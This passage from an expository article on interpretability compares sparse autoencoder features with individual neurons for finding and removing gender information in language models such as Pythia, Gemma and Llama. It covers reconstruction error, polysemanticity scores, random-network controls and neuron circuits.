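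An SAE also fails to reproduce part of the activations. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that this error made up between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. Even a small error can worsen the model's predictions. At one point in the middle of the model, the SAE explained 96 per cent of the variance in the running representation, but replacing that representation with the SAE's version raised the prediction loss by 0.55. That is equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next word by about 42 per cent on a typical token. Researchers often add the error back to avoid this damage, but any gender information in the error then remains when they delete features. Neurons leave no such error because they are the model's own units.

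### How much less polysemantic are features?

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how much SAEs reduce polysemanticity in Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. Their five datasets covered parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories, but not gender. For each category, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then counted the units that appeared on every list.

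For the four parts of speech in Gemma, the overlap was about 38 per cent for neurons, 18 per cent for an SAE with 16,000 features, and lower still for one with 65,000. But a unit can appear on every list without having several meanings. The general neurons of Llama-7B would probably be on every list if the texts included the start marker, because they are strongly active at that marker whatever the topic.

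Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full range of each unit's activations. A neuron may respond to both sport and business, for example, but much more strongly to sport. They scored how well each unit's activations separate the categories, from 0, when all categories have the same distribution of activations, to 1, when the distributions don't overlap.

| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions |
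|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Features separated the categories better in all five datasets, though far from perfectly. The score may overstate how well they do, because a unit gets a 1 if all its activations belong to one category, so a feature that fired only once would have a perfect score. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more rare features, which could account for some of their advantage. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) criticises scores of this type for requiring labels from outside the model. Without labels for gender, these scores can't detect a neuron that mixes gender with something else. The "neurons" were also coordinates of the running representation, as in some of the comparisons by Marks and colleagues, so the study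 provides little evidence about hidden feed-forward units.

Their experiments on removing concepts are more relevant to gender neurons. They tested whether an intervention reduced accuracy or confidence on the chosen concept more than on the others. When they set the most active units to zero, features did better than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, about what we would expect by chance. Features did better in 38 of 40 when they used a gentler method, which reduces each activation according to how likely it is to come from the concept:

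$$\tilde{x} = \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the unit's activation and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the target concept produced it, assuming all concepts are equally common. The method does not change activations far from the concept's average.

This can also help with a polysemantic neuron. The imaginary neuron from earlier had an activation of 3 for "she", 2 for nursing and 1 for ballet. To remove "she", the method would reduce an activation of 3 to zero and leave 2 and 1 unchanged, while ordinary deletion would remove all three concepts. The method would be less useful for an entangled neuron. If "sister" and "nurse" produced the same range of activations, $\pi(x)$ would be 0.5 for both, and trying to remove only the stereotype would halve both signals.

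### Good scores from random networks

A feature can be readable without being something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, including versions with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for random models scored about as well as those for trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe their features.

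One plausible reason is that even a random network tends to give similar activations to the same word. An SAE can then learn a feature for "she" just because the word appears often. Such a feature would be easy to describe but wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about gender. Vig and colleagues found almost no gender effect in their untrained copy of GPT-2, so measuring how an intervention changes the output can reveal a difference that these scores miss.

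Removing the features SHIFT selected changed the classifier's answers in the intended way, which is a stronger test than whether the features are readable. But many of those features detected gendered words, and an SAE might also find such features in a random network. Repeating SHIFT on a random network would show how much the method depends on what Pythia learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine control, along with measures of how abstract a feature is. The same control would be useful for neuron descriptions, since a neuron that responds to one common word can also be easy to describe.

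### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons. They used the subject-verb agreement test from Marks and colleagues, in which a model must choose "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Each prompt is paired with one of the opposite grammatical number. For each of the four kinds of sentence in the test, they selected a circuit on 300 pairs and tested it on another 40.

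Circuits were scored on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average, and is ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit's own units are set to their averages instead, and is ideally 0. Both shares are measured against a baseline with every unit set to its average.

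In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 nodes (mostly features, plus some SAE errors) to recover most of the performance, but about 1,500 neurons to recover half. Arora and colleagues later made two changes and tested them mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

They replaced the coordinates of the feed-forward output with the activations of the hidden neurons, the numbers $a_k(x)$ in the formula for a feed-forward layer. One neuron can change thousands of output coordinates, so a circuit may need many coordinates to include the effect of a single neuron. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar faithfulness and completeness. The results were similar for two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

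That left a smaller gap between neurons and features, which they closed with a different attribution method called RelP. Integrated gradients needs several passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks. RelP runs the model once and then treats some of the values from that run as constants: the attention weights, the divisors that normalise each layer's input, and part of the activation function. This makes the network simple enough for a single gradient calculation:

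$$\mathrm{RelP}(a) = \Delta a\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a}$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts, and $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb. The researchers use the simplified network only to assign credit, and they test the resulting circuit on the original model.

Gated neurons need one further correction because their activation is a product of two inputs. In the example from the first section, the inputs were 3 and −2, and the activation was about −5.7. Multiplying each input by its gradient would give each a credit of −5.7, which adds up to −11.4, twice the activation. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to −5.7.

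With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron is counted separately at each position in a sentence, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons. SAE features did about as well, so on this task neurons gave similarly small circuits without the need to train an SAE. The result held when the method had no partner prompts to compare.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

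The comparison also depends on the SAEs, which came from an existing collection and were trained on layer outputs, not on the hidden activations that Bricken and colleagues used. Better SAEs might produce smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues didn't repeat the profession test, so we don't know whether hidden neurons could match SHIFT on it. Their results and the more favourable neuron audits of 2026 are reasons to run that test.

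### Does a small circuit mean that neurons have one meaning?

A small circuit means that few neurons matter for one task, but those neurons may also have other functions. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 alone would form a perfect circuit for prompts that contain only gender, even though it also helps store legal text and arithmetic.

Some neurons in the agreement circuits seem to have more than one function. Arora and colleagues read the examples that activated these neurons and found that L19N12056 responded negatively to plural subjects in English, such as "they". It responded positively, though less cleanly, to what seemed to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Both responses involve plurals, but they push the model in opposite directions, so "plural" can't fully describe what the neuron does. Another neuron, L30N11158, responded positively to the English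 pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

Other neurons had a clear effect on a single task. To answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. One neuron, L23N8079, seemed to help with the second step. By changing only its activation, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of their 50 questions. This is strong evidence that the neuron matters for these questions, but the researchers didn't test what else it does.

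The researchers also looked for neurons involved in guessing a user's gender. In one prompt, the user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for a Wikipedia-style profile, and the model fills in the gender line with "Male". Other prompts describe female and non-binary users. The researchers scored how much each neuron contributed to the output, then used AUROC to measure how well that contribution separated one group of users from the other two. AUROC is the chance that the neuron contributes more for a random user in the group than for a random user outside it. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and both 0 and 1 mean perfect separation.

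| Neuron | Group | AUROC | Contribution in the group | Contribution outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L24N4684 | Male | 1.000 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| L25N5082 | Female | 0.902 | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| L18N7765 | Non-binary | 0.999 | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| L0N6791 | Non-binary | 0.010 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| L9N4255 | Non-binary | 0.012 | 9.7% | 13.5% |

Automatic descriptions linked the first three neurons to gender markers, gender indicators and gender identity. All three are plausible gender neurons. The gym example shows that the model's predictions can be based on stereotypes.

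The last two neurons show why high separation isn't enough. L0N6791 responds to the word "gender", which appears in every profile, so the neuron probably activates about equally for all users. L9N4255 is one of twelve neurons that the researchers found in every circuit and manually excluded from their main analysis because they were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task. Seven of the twelve appear in the gender results, and all seven separate non-binary users from the rest.

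A neuron's attribution score depends on the rest of the network as well as on its own activation. The contributions in the table are shares of the output score. If neurons such as L18N7765 contribute more for non-binary users, an always-active neuron's share can fall even though its activation hasn't changed. A researcher could check for this by comparing activations as well as attribution scores.

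Arora and colleagues report no experiments that changed or deleted these gender neurons, and they didn't compare users whose gender the model must infer with users who state it. If L25N5082 contributed just as much for a user who called herself a mother as for one who mentioned a stereotypically feminine hobby, it would be entangled in the same way as the neurons in GKnow.
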